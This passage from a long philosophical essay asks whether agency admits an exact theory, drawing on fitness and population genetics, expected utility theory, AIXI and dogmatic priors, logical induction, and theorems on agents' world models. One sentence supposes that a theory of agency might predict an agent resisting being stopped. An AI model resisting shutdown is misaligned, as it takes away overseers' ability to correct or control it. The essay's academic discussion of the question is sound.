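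Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion follows. A fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium presumably have little in common physically, but biologists have many general results about the sources and consequences of differences in fitness. He suspected Rosenberg of assuming that we must know the thousands of physical laws beneath a law about fitness before we can know the law itself. That assumption looks wrong, because people knew that squeezing a gas raises its pressure long before they knew about molecules.

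Sober took his diagram of the argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who drew it with sciences such as psychology in mind. Two people can share a belief even if their brains differ in detail, and on some views a computer could share it too. If Rosenberg's argument worked, it would count against laws about beliefs and goals as much as against laws about fitness. Since the argument fails, the physical variety of agents is weak evidence that there are no laws about them.

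Even if there are laws about what fitness does, a narrower version of Rosenberg's claim may still hold, namely that no laws derive fitness from traits. Weber (1996) also disputed this version, arguing that fitness depends causally on an organism's physical properties. Biologists can therefore use those properties to explain differences in fitness, he argued, and some of these explanations apply to a wide range of cases. He based his argument on optimality theory, in which biologists work out which version of a trait would give an organism the most descendants.

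A well-known result of this kind concerns wasps that lay their eggs in the same patch, where the young mate with each other before the daughters fly off. In 1967 William Hamilton asked what fraction of a mother's eggs should be sons. If n mothers share the patch and lay equally many eggs, and one mother makes a fraction s of hers sons while the others use a fraction r, her fitness is proportional to

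W = (1 − s) + [s / (s + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

The term 1 − s represents her daughters. The rest is the number of females in the patch fertilised by her sons, which equals her sons' share of all the males times the number of females. When every mother lays a fraction (n − 1)/2n of sons, none can do better by changing her own fraction. This fraction is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as the number of mothers grows. A mother alone should lay only enough sons to fertilise her daughters, because any others would just compete with their brothers. Biologists have since found that many such wasps lay a larger share of sons when more mothers share a patch, often in roughly the predicted proportions.

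So biologists can sometimes write a simple equation for fitness in terms of a trait, much as physicists can find the speed of two joined carts without knowing what they are made of. Hamilton did this by comparing mothers that differed only in the fraction of their offspring that were sons. Biologists can't use the equation to compare a wasp that has more sons with one that has better eyesight.

Beatty also doubted that biology has laws because its regularities are accidents of history. In most sexual species, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering an egg or sperm. But some genes are passed on more than half the time, and the even split is itself a product of evolution that might have gone otherwise. Sober replied that if certain starting conditions produced the even split, there should be a further generalisation that those conditions always produce it. This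 generalisation need not depend on the accident. The reply is reasonable, but the further generalisation may be too long to write down. A regularity among human agents, or among AI systems trained in one particular way, could also hold only because of how they came about.

### One generation of selection

Once someone supplies the fitness values, the mathematics of selection is easy. Suppose half the cells in a flask are of type A, with a fitness of 1.1, and half are of type B, with a fitness of 1.0, where fitness is the expected number of descendants per cell in the next generation. Average fitness is 1.05, and A's share of the next generation is

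0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05 = 0.55 / 1.05 = 0.524

If the fitnesses stay the same, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. A then makes up 72% of the population after ten generations and 99% after fifty.

These are expected shares. In a population of N cells, chance makes the actual share vary by about √(0.25/N) each generation. That is 0.05 with 100 cells, twice the change expected from selection, and 0.0005 with a million. Biologists call these random changes genetic drift.

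The same change follows from an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s and that Filan cited in the debate as an example of how formal evolutionary theory is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is any numerical trait, w is the number of offspring each parent leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term covers any systematic difference between offspring and their own parents, and is zero for cells that copy themselves exactly.

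The derivation takes three lines of algebra. With exact copying, the average trait among the offspring is the parents' average weighted by how many offspring each one left, which is E(wz)/w̄. Subtracting the parents' unweighted average, z̄, gives [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄, and the bracketed expression is by definition the covariance of w and z. In the flask, let z be 1 for A cells and 0 for B cells, so that z̄ is A's share. Then E(wz) = 0.55 and w̄z̄ = 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525. The covariance is 0.025, and dividing it by 1.05 gives 0.024, the rise in A's share from 0.5 to 0.524.

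That derivation uses no facts about living things, so the equation holds for any population in which someone can match offspring to parents, even if all the differences in w were due to luck. A biologist who counts the offspring afterwards and puts in the numbers will find it exactly correct, whatever happened. The equation is an identity, like the definition of momentum as mass times velocity, so it cannot forecast anything by itself. A forecast requires a further assumption that could be false, such as that the fitnesses measured last month will still hold next month. Forecasting the generation after next also requires the new covariance, which the equation does not provide.

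Sober's main example, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), is similar. It equates the rate at which fitness increases in a population with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. In the flask, the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing it by average fitness, which is necessary when generations are separate, gives 0.0024, and average fitness rises from 1.05 to 1.0524. Sober calls the theorem a mathematical truth about populations of a certain sort, but he still counts it as a law because it covers every such population and supports claims about what would have happened if the variance had been different. Beatty and Rosenberg reserve the word "law" for statements that observations could refute. Sober agrees with Beatty that evolution has no laws of that kind, so the three hardly differ on the facts.

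Sober also shows what biologists usually disagree about. Motoo Kimura's theory of neutral evolution describes genes whose effects are so slight that chance determines whether they spread or disappear. The theory applies when population size times the gene's advantage is far below one. Biologists argued for decades about how many genes meet that condition, but he points out that they never disputed the model itself, read as a set of if-then statements.

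### Bacteria, stick insects and viruses

Biologists have tested how well measured fitness supports forecasts, and Richard Lenski has had some of the best conditions for doing so. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day his team moved 1% of each population into fresh sugar solution, where the cells went through six or seven generations, and every 500 generations the team froze a sample. They could later revive frozen bacteria, grow evolved cells and their ancestors in the same flask, and compare their growth rates. The team measures fitness as the ratio of the two rates, which can be calculated without knowing anything about the cells' traits.

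Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a ceiling. The other was a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling:

w = (1 + bt)<sup>a</sup>

Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor, t is time in generations, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbola. With constants estimated from only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted fitness over the remaining 30,000 accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. By the end the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor. The exponent a is only about 0.1, so late in the experiment fitness rises by about a quarter each time the number of generations grows tenfold.

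The power law forecasts fitness well with only two constants, but it leaves out almost everything about the cells, including which genes changed and in what order. Nor could anyone have used it to predict that one of the twelve populations would begin to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations. The solution had contained citrate from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it when oxygen is present. When the team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

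Results are more uneven in the wild. *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects* (Nosil et al., 2018) used 25 years of records from California. The insects are green or dark, and some of the green ones have a white stripe along the back. Data from earlier years predicted 86% of the change in the stripe's frequency, but 14% of the change in colour frequencies.

Both traits help the insects hide, and selection acts on both, but in different ways. The rarer pattern does better, probably because birds learn to look for the common one. Stripes therefore decline when they become common, and their frequency rises and falls regularly. Colour depends on a balance of several pressures and on the weather, which the team could not predict. In 2024 Nosil and another group of colleagues reported the same swings in stripe frequency in all ten populations they had followed,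 but found that larger changes over longer periods depend on which mutations happen to arise.

The forecasts for the stripe worked because the researchers knew how its advantage changed with frequency. If they had instead measured the advantage in a year when the stripe was rare and put that number into the formula for the flask, which assumes constant fitness, they would have wrongly predicted that stripes would take over.

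Manufacturers need most of a year to produce influenza vaccine, so experts have to choose the strains long before the season begins. In *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (2020), Huddleston and colleagues estimated the fitness of each strain and projected its frequency a year ahead with the exponential version of the formula for the flask. They then counted how many amino acids separated the predicted virus population from the real one. Their best models estimated how much damage a strain's mutations do and combined this with either the strain's recent growth or laboratory measurements of how well it escapes existing immunity. These models did better than assuming that the mixture of strains would not change, but considerable error remained.

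*Limited predictability of amino acid substitutions in seasonal influenza viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix et al., 2021), by some of the same researchers, was more pessimistic. It found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was, as would be expected without selection. Mutations that had been rising showed little tendency to keep rising. Because selection on influenza is strong, the researchers concluded that common models of steady selection describe it poorly.

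Forecasts over shorter periods are more accurate. In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) made retrospective forecasts for 2022, using only the data available at each forecast date. Their simplest model gives each variant a constant growth advantage. In countries with good genetic surveillance, its forecasts of variant frequencies 30 days ahead had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points and a mean error of about 6. Most forecasts were therefore very close, but a minority were far off. The frequency of a nearly absent or nearly universal variant is easy to forecast, so I expect the large errors came from variants in the middle of their rise.

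Influenza forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. In *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy of seasonal influenza A/H3N2* (2025), Huddleston and Bedford shortened the forecast from twelve months to six and then to three, and the average error fell by about a quarter and then by about half. Over a longer period, more people become immune to the common strains, and mutations appear that did not exist when the forecast was made. Growing errors also limit how far ahead astronomers can predict the Earth's position, but the set of planets stays the same, while influenza forecasters also have to deal with new strains.

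### What "like fitness" could mean

The comparison between agency and fitness has at least three readings, and they suggest quite different expectations.

Ngo's own words were about one organism's fitness function, an equation that gives its fitness from its traits. On this reading he is largely right. Biologists can write such an equation for one trait with the others held fixed, as Hamilton's wasps show, and they can get some useful information from genetic sequences, as in the influenza models, but nobody can write the equation for a whole zebra. Demski went further and said that, if pressed, people have to admit that no such function exists, because each organism starts in a slightly different place, nearer to some food sources than others, and so faces its own environment.

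Kosoy objected that fitness is perfectly definable as the expected behaviour of the number of an organism's descendants. She wrote that "descendant" is a less sharp concept than momentum but is quite precise under normal conditions. This is true, but it doesn't refute Ngo's claim that no one could calculate fitness from traits, because a definition in terms of descendants doesn't help with that calculation. Her stronger point was that biologists can study which evolutionary dynamics are possible, and how they depend on the environment, without an equation for any particular animal.

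That is the subject of population genetics, which suggests another way to read the comparison. Filan described evolutionary theory as quite mathematical, with some inputs, such as fitness, that are hard to specify. He had made a similar point about electromagnetism, where engineers need materials science to find a substance's permittivity, a number describing how it responds to an electric field. Shah was sceptical about a precise theory of rationality, but granted that anyone who can estimate fitness, either from data or by controlling the environment, can make very precise and accurate predictions.

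The Price equation is poor evidence for this, since no observation could contradict it. The bacteria and the 30-day forecasts of Covid variants are much better evidence, and they support Shah's concession where conditions are constant or the period is short. The colour of stick insects and the year-ahead forecasts of influenza show that the concession is too generous as a general statement. Filan's comparison also leaves out a difference in how long measurements stay accurate. Engineers can look up the permittivity of a piece of glass in a table because it will be the same next year, whereas the advantage of a striped back shrinks as stripes spread. This difference, more than its equations, is why population genetics falls short of physics.

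If agency is like fitness in this sense, a theory of agents could have exact equations that take an agent's preferences and beliefs as inputs. Someone who had measured how much the woman on the last train values a quiet seat could use that number to predict her behaviour next week, but the prediction would be only as good as the assumption that she still values the seat as much.

People can also mean qualitative evolutionary explanation, which doesn't require measuring fitness. For example, overusing an antibiotic should cause resistant bacteria to spread, because the drug kills their competitors. This argument predicts the direction of change but not when it will happen or which mutation will be involved, so it is what Hayek called a pattern prediction. Shah doubted that the general insight, that organisms' parts came about through a process that favours reproduction, would have had much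 influence on medicine or biology without the mathematics of selection and the discovery of genes. Another participant replied that nobody would have found the mathematics without the insight. A similar theory of agency might predict, for example, that an agent will resist being stopped, but not how or when.

Demski thought the bystander effect would make a clearer contrast with momentum than fitness does. The effect comes from experiments like the one John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Each student sat alone and talked to others over an intercom until one of the others, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Before the fit ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

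If several bystanders had really been present and had acted independently at those rates, the chance that at least one would help would have been 1 − 0.38² = 86% with two bystanders and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% with five, almost the same as with one. This agreement is probably luck rather than evidence of a law, because two of the three groups had only 13 students each. Real bystanders can also see what the others are doing, so they may not act independently. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Somebody stepped in about nine times out of ten, and more bystanders made it more likely that at least one would.

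Social psychologists can say that each person tends to help less when others are present, and can list conditions that weaken this tendency. They have no equation for calculating the probability of help from the number of bystanders, the danger and the place. They also have no quantity that they can measure in one setting and use in another, whereas biologists can at least reuse a measurement of a bacterium's fitness as long as conditions in the flask stay the same.

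## Exact theories of ideal agents

Decision theorists have a quantity that should carry over from one setting to another, which social psychologists lack in the case of bystanders. This quantity is utility, a number for each outcome that expresses how much an agent wants it. Someone who had measured a person's utilities in one set of choices could use them to predict her choices in another, much as a physicist can weigh a cart once and use its mass in every later collision. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions.

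### Expected utility and the money pump

Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result. They assumed four things about the agent:

- Of any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
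- They are continuous, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- They are independent of anything the options share, so if it prefers A to B, it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, someone can assign a utility u to every outcome x so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

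EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the preferences fix everything else. The agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility.

Suppose the woman at the station can get home by train, get home by an expensive taxi, or spend the night on a bench. Give the train a utility of 1 and the bench 0. If she is indifferent between the taxi and an 80% chance of the train with a 20% risk of the bench, the taxi's utility is 0.8. Her friend can now predict a choice she has never faced. A coin toss between the train and the taxi has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and an 85% chance of the train with a 15% risk of the bench has 0.85, so she should take the coin toss. She might not, since people often violate the independence condition in experiments, but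 this shows that the prediction can be tested.

The best-known argument for obeying the conditions is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who owns C, might pay a pound to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She would then own what she started with and be three pounds poorer, and a trader could repeat the swaps if her preferences stayed the same.

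This argument supports one of the ideas Ngo attributed to rationality realists, that contradictory preferences are bad even when nobody can see how they would do harm. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the woman may notice the pattern and refuse the next swap, or may never meet such a trader. Cyclic preferences should be rare where people make a living by exploiting them, as in financial markets, but the argument gives little reason to expect them to be rare in someone's choice of holidays. It also doesn't support the condition that any two lotteries be comparable, because someone who can't compare two things can decline to trade them.

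### The emptiness objection

The friend's prediction depended on treating the evening as having three possible outcomes. Nothing in the theorem requires this. An outcome can be an entire history of the world, including everything the agent does, and then every possible behaviour maximises some utility function:

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happens, and 0 for every other history

Shah made this objection in a 2018 essay, responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI would avoid being money-pumped, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in the world. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches. If histories in which it makes exactly those twitches are given a utility of 1, the robot maximises expected utility perfectly, so maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in the world.

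The objection applies to the money pump as well. A woman who pays three pounds to end up where she began maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly that. Beliefs can also be chosen to fit the behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. On this reading, expected utility theory is exact but has no empirical content, like the Price equation.

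A defender can reply that the theory gains content once someone names a few outcomes in advance and treats everything else as irrelevant. With five outcomes there are ten pairs to choose between and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which only 120 fit a consistent ranking, so the theory rules out 88% of them. With ten outcomes it rules out all but about one in ten million. A defender can also point out, correctly, that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions cover preferences among all lotteries, including ones the agent never meets, and that such preferences could easily break the rules. This reply is weaker because observers see choices, not preferences.

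So the theory can place strict limits on an agent's choices, but only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes the agent cares about. If the woman chooses tea over coffee in the morning and coffee over tea at night, either her choices are inconsistent or the time of day matters to her. The theorem cannot settle which, so whoever applies it has to find out some other way, just as a biologist who uses the equations of selection has to measure fitness.

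### A description, a device or a norm

Social scientists have a related dispute over the assumption that people are rational. In *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, Tiefensee (2015) defines a rational agent as one that chooses the best means to its end, given its beliefs. Realists take the assumption as a roughly true description of how people's minds work. Instrumentalists take it as a useful fiction that social scientists may keep as long as it helps them predict what people do. The dispute is not about whether people multiply probabilities by utilities in their heads, because a utility function only summarises preferences mathematically.

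Tiefensee thinks both camps are wrong, because calling someone rational means judging him by a standard. She adds, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that observers need this standard to recognise anyone as an agent. When a man drinks from a glass, an observer attributes to him a desire for water and a belief that the glass contains some, because these would make sense of the drinking. If no beliefs and desires made sense of anything he did, the observer would stop regarding him as an agent. Experiments can therefore reveal particular lapses, such as wishful thinking or weakness of will, but not that agents in general are irrational.

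If she is right, "agents are rational" is more like the definition of momentum than the law that momentum is conserved, and any predictions must come from further claims about what particular agents want and believe. She discusses one such claim, that people maximise their material self-interest using objectively correct probabilities, and accepts that observers can test whether people have those desires and beliefs.

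However, her argument leaves more to observation than this. In her view, how irrational someone can be and still count as an agent is a question about norms. But how irrational a particular person is remains a matter of fact, which anyone who wants to predict his behaviour needs to know.

### AIXI

Expected utility theory specifies neither an agent's beliefs nor its desires. Hutter's AIXI, which Ngo set aside as a brute-force scheme, was an attempt to specify the beliefs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes AIXI as having no adjustable parameters and assuming only that the agent's environment follows some probability distribution that a computer could generate.

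AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number, and this continues until a final cycle m. It chooses each action by the rule

aₖ = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ<sub>q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that represents a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and choosing U amounts to choosing a programming language. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly the given observations and rewards, and gives each program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler worlds count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from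 now on. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards at each step and assume that the agent will choose its best action at every later step. "Arg max" selects the action with the highest result.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 in the first program, which is 20 bits long, and no reward in the second, which is 23 bits long. The shorter program has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times the weight, so pulling the lever has an expected reward of 8/9. If the only alternative is a certain reward of 0.5, AIXI pulls the lever. If no reward comes, it discards the shorter program.

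Hutter offers AIXI partly as a definition. He notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not help build a machine that drives a car or survives in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems well enough. He also says there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

No computer can run AIXI, because evaluating the last sum would require identifying which of infinitely many programs produce a given output. Some programs run forever without producing it, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which is restricted to programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>. If l is 100, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A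 machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years even if t were 1.

An ideal that nobody can build could still be a useful standard, as the frictionless plane is, if it were definite. AIXI is not fully definite, because it leaves open the choice of programming language U.

### How much depends on the language

The choice of programming language hardly matters for a system that only predicts. A program written in one language will run in another if someone puts a translator in front of it, so the length of the shortest program for a task differs between the two languages by at most the length of a translator. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing the language therefore changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor that starts with odd beliefs corrects them as it observes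 more data.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct some of its errors. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but never rewards it again once it deviates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the language can be chosen so that AIXI gives this world a probability of about 99%. Deviating then has an expected reward of less than 0.01, so AIXI keeps doing nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than that. Experience never lowers the 99%, because an agent that does not deviate sees exactly what it would have seen in a normal world.

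The result is even stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, because for every policy there is a language that makes it the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter sum this up as "every policy is an AIXI". They also construct a language in which all policies are equally good, because each program begins with bits that scramble the agent's actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same weakness, since its weights depend on the language. AIXI scores close to the minimum in some languages, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it.

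These languages are contrived. The one that makes all policies equal, for example, has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime in cycles. But we can't rule them out by insisting on a natural language, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Making the agent explore is more promising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a time as if that world were real. An agent that does this will eventually try the forbidden action and discover that nothing terrible happens. This improves the agent's long-run performance, but an observer who doesn't know its language still cannot predict what it will do first.

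The emptiness objection therefore has a counterpart for beliefs. An observer can fit any history by choosing the utility function freely. Even with the rewards fixed, he can fit any policy by choosing the language freely, so he has to specify both the utility function and the language to predict anything.

### Hardware and logical induction

Demski inferred from this that a theory of agents with limited computing power must depend on their hardware. Even AIXI, which has no such limits, depends on a choice of language, and for limited agents the hardware determines which calculations are fast. The minimum of seven comparisons for sorting five cards, for example, does not apply to a machine that can read the number on each card and put it straight into a numbered slot. If the best way to think depends this much on the thinker's machinery, a theory of bounded rationality may have a messy input,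 much as theories of selection do.

Filan hoped for a way round this. His comparison with electromagnetism suggests keeping the equations general and putting the hardware in as a measured quantity, as engineers do with permittivity. Another approach comes from complexity theorists, who count a method as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Ordinary computers can simulate one another within this limit, so a method that is efficient on one is efficient on all of them.

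Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, takes the second approach. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The reasoner works like a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, and that price is its probability for the statement. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be provable. Traders buy and sell shares according to fixed rules that a computer can carry out efficiently. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

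Some digits of π are too far out for anyone to calculate soon. If a reasoner faced a series of claims that particular ones are 7s, and priced every claim at 0.5, a trader could sell a share in each. About one in ten claims would turn out true, so the trader would gain 0.4 per share on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for these claims must therefore approach 0.1, provided that no efficient rule predicts the digits any better. A sensible mathematician would give the same estimate, and the result makes precise one sense in which a guess about an unproved statement can be good.

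As with the money pump, the reasoner must avoid being exploited, but only by traders with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this by simulating an ever longer list of traders and searching each day for prices at which they cannot jointly profit. They proved that its probabilities become consistent with one another in the limit, and that it learns patterns like the one in the digits long before proofs are available. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

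Ngo grouped logical induction with AIXI, as a study of the limit of perfect rationality. Demski objected that its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded, because it presents rationality as a way of improving rather than an ideal that a reasoner approaches. Demski is right about the set-up, since the reasoner's computing power is always limited, but the guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor. The theory is independent of hardware largely because its guarantees don't cover any particular day, which is what a forecaster usually needs to know about.

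### What capable agents must know

Some recent theorems assume only that an agent does well at a wide range of tasks, not that its preferences obey consistency axioms. They show that such an agent must have information about its world.

An influential 1970 theorem made a similar claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But its proof supports only a weaker claim. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

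In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision based on what it observes, such as a doctor who sorts patients by risk. They assume that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its success, and that the best decision depends on the environment. They also assume that the agent still decides well after changes to any of the relevant variables, as long as someone tells it what has changed. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions which of those variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible results, the errors in this causal model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

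The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whenever the probability of an infection exceeds one half, and an unknown share p of the patients on a ward are infected. She then learns that an accident has infected each patient with probability q, regardless of their condition before. The infected share is now q + (1 − q)p. If she starts to treat everyone once q exceeds 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so her decisions alone reveal that p = 0.2, or one patient in five, before the accident. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments and compared the errors in the models they recovered with the agents' shortfalls.

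Richens and colleagues extended the approach to agents that act over many steps and change their surroundings. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, the odds never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other. The agent receives goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. They assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, an observer can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

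|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a robot's gripper drops a box with probability 0.3. The robot's goal is to declare correctly, before making ten lifts, whether at most r of them will fail or more than r will. The chance of at most two failures is 38%, so when r is 2 a perfect robot declares "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65%, so when r is 3 it declares "at most three". The switch between 2 and 3 shows that the gripper fails about three times in ten.

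With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the formula limits the error to about 0.11. Reducing that to about 0.01 takes goals roughly a hundred times as deep. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so a very capable agent may know almost nothing about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not the odds.

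They also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n. Nayebi (2026) later explained part of this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proving a version of the theorem in which the agent has to do well only on average over the test goals and may choose its actions partly at random. The tradeoff is that his bound on the average error never falls below the agent's average shortfall, however deep the goals are.

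Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices, provided that δ is below one half, because an agent with a larger shortfall could toss a coin between the two declarations and reveal nothing. He extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in, even when all states look alike. This extension is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to the hidden states, and with no time limit an agent can achieve them by wandering at random once it has made the right declaration, possibly without noticing that it has succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations.

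An observer cannot conclude anything about matters that the goals never test, either. Nayebi also shows that even a perfect agent's policy does not generally reveal what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, two levers that each pay out half the time might always pay out together or never pay out together. An agent that can pull only one at a time may do equally well in both cases.

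These theorems have more content than the claim that agents maximise expected utility, because their main assumption is a level of performance that a real system can fail to reach. This assumption can be hard to check. For example, confirming that an agent comes within 10% of the best possible chance of success requires knowing that best chance, which depends on the probabilities that the theorem is supposed to recover. An experimenter knows these probabilities in a simulation, but in an unfamiliar environment would have to assume the agent's competence or estimate it in some other way.

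An observer who is satisfied that a warehouse robot meets the conditions can conclude that its policy contains accurate odds for the events its tasks depend on, and can extract them without opening the robot up. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the robot uses those odds to plan. They also point out that they infer facts about an agent's world from its behaviour and goals. Predicting behaviour requires the reverse, inferring the agent's actions from its world and goal. Even an observer who knows the world and the goal can often predict only that the robot will probably get the box to its shelf, because competence does not determine which of two equally good routes it will take.

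## Whether agency is a definite property of a physical system

Theorems about capable agents start from a system that someone has already identified as an agent. Physicists don't need a similar step before calculating momentum, because every moving body has it. Two people who measure a body's mass and velocity will agree on its momentum, even if the body is unlike anything they have seen. A comparable rule for agency would let them determine whether any system is an agent, and perhaps how much of one.

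Such a rule is needed for the cases between people, who are clearly agents, and stones, which almost nobody would call agents. A thermostat turns on a heater when the room gets cold. A bacterium swims towards sugar. An ant colony shifts its foraging trails when its food moves, although each ant only lays and follows scent. A chess program usually beats its programmers. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes two computer scientists, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who complained in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living things as agents, but under a weak working definition that accepts any goal.

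### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended an account of agency that depends only on how people predict things. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to a thing's parts, which works well for a falling stone. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what its makers intended, which is how most people predict a thermostat. The intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires, is the only practical way to predict a strong chess program. On this view, a system is an agent if people can predict it well by taking the intentional stance, and with less effort than by taking the other two.

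Predictions from the intentional stance can be rather loose. Dennett estimated that it usually rules out only about 90% of a chess opponent's legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, a player who knows that her opponent wants to win still has about three to consider.

Critics suspected that beliefs and desires were then just useful fictions. To show that there is a middle position, Dennett printed a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, and then several copies in which he had changed some of the dots at random. Sending any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A cheaper way is to describe the bars and then correct the wrong dots. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the corrections take about

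900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and about 730 if 25% are, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. If half are wrong, it takes all 900 and the bars have disappeared. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

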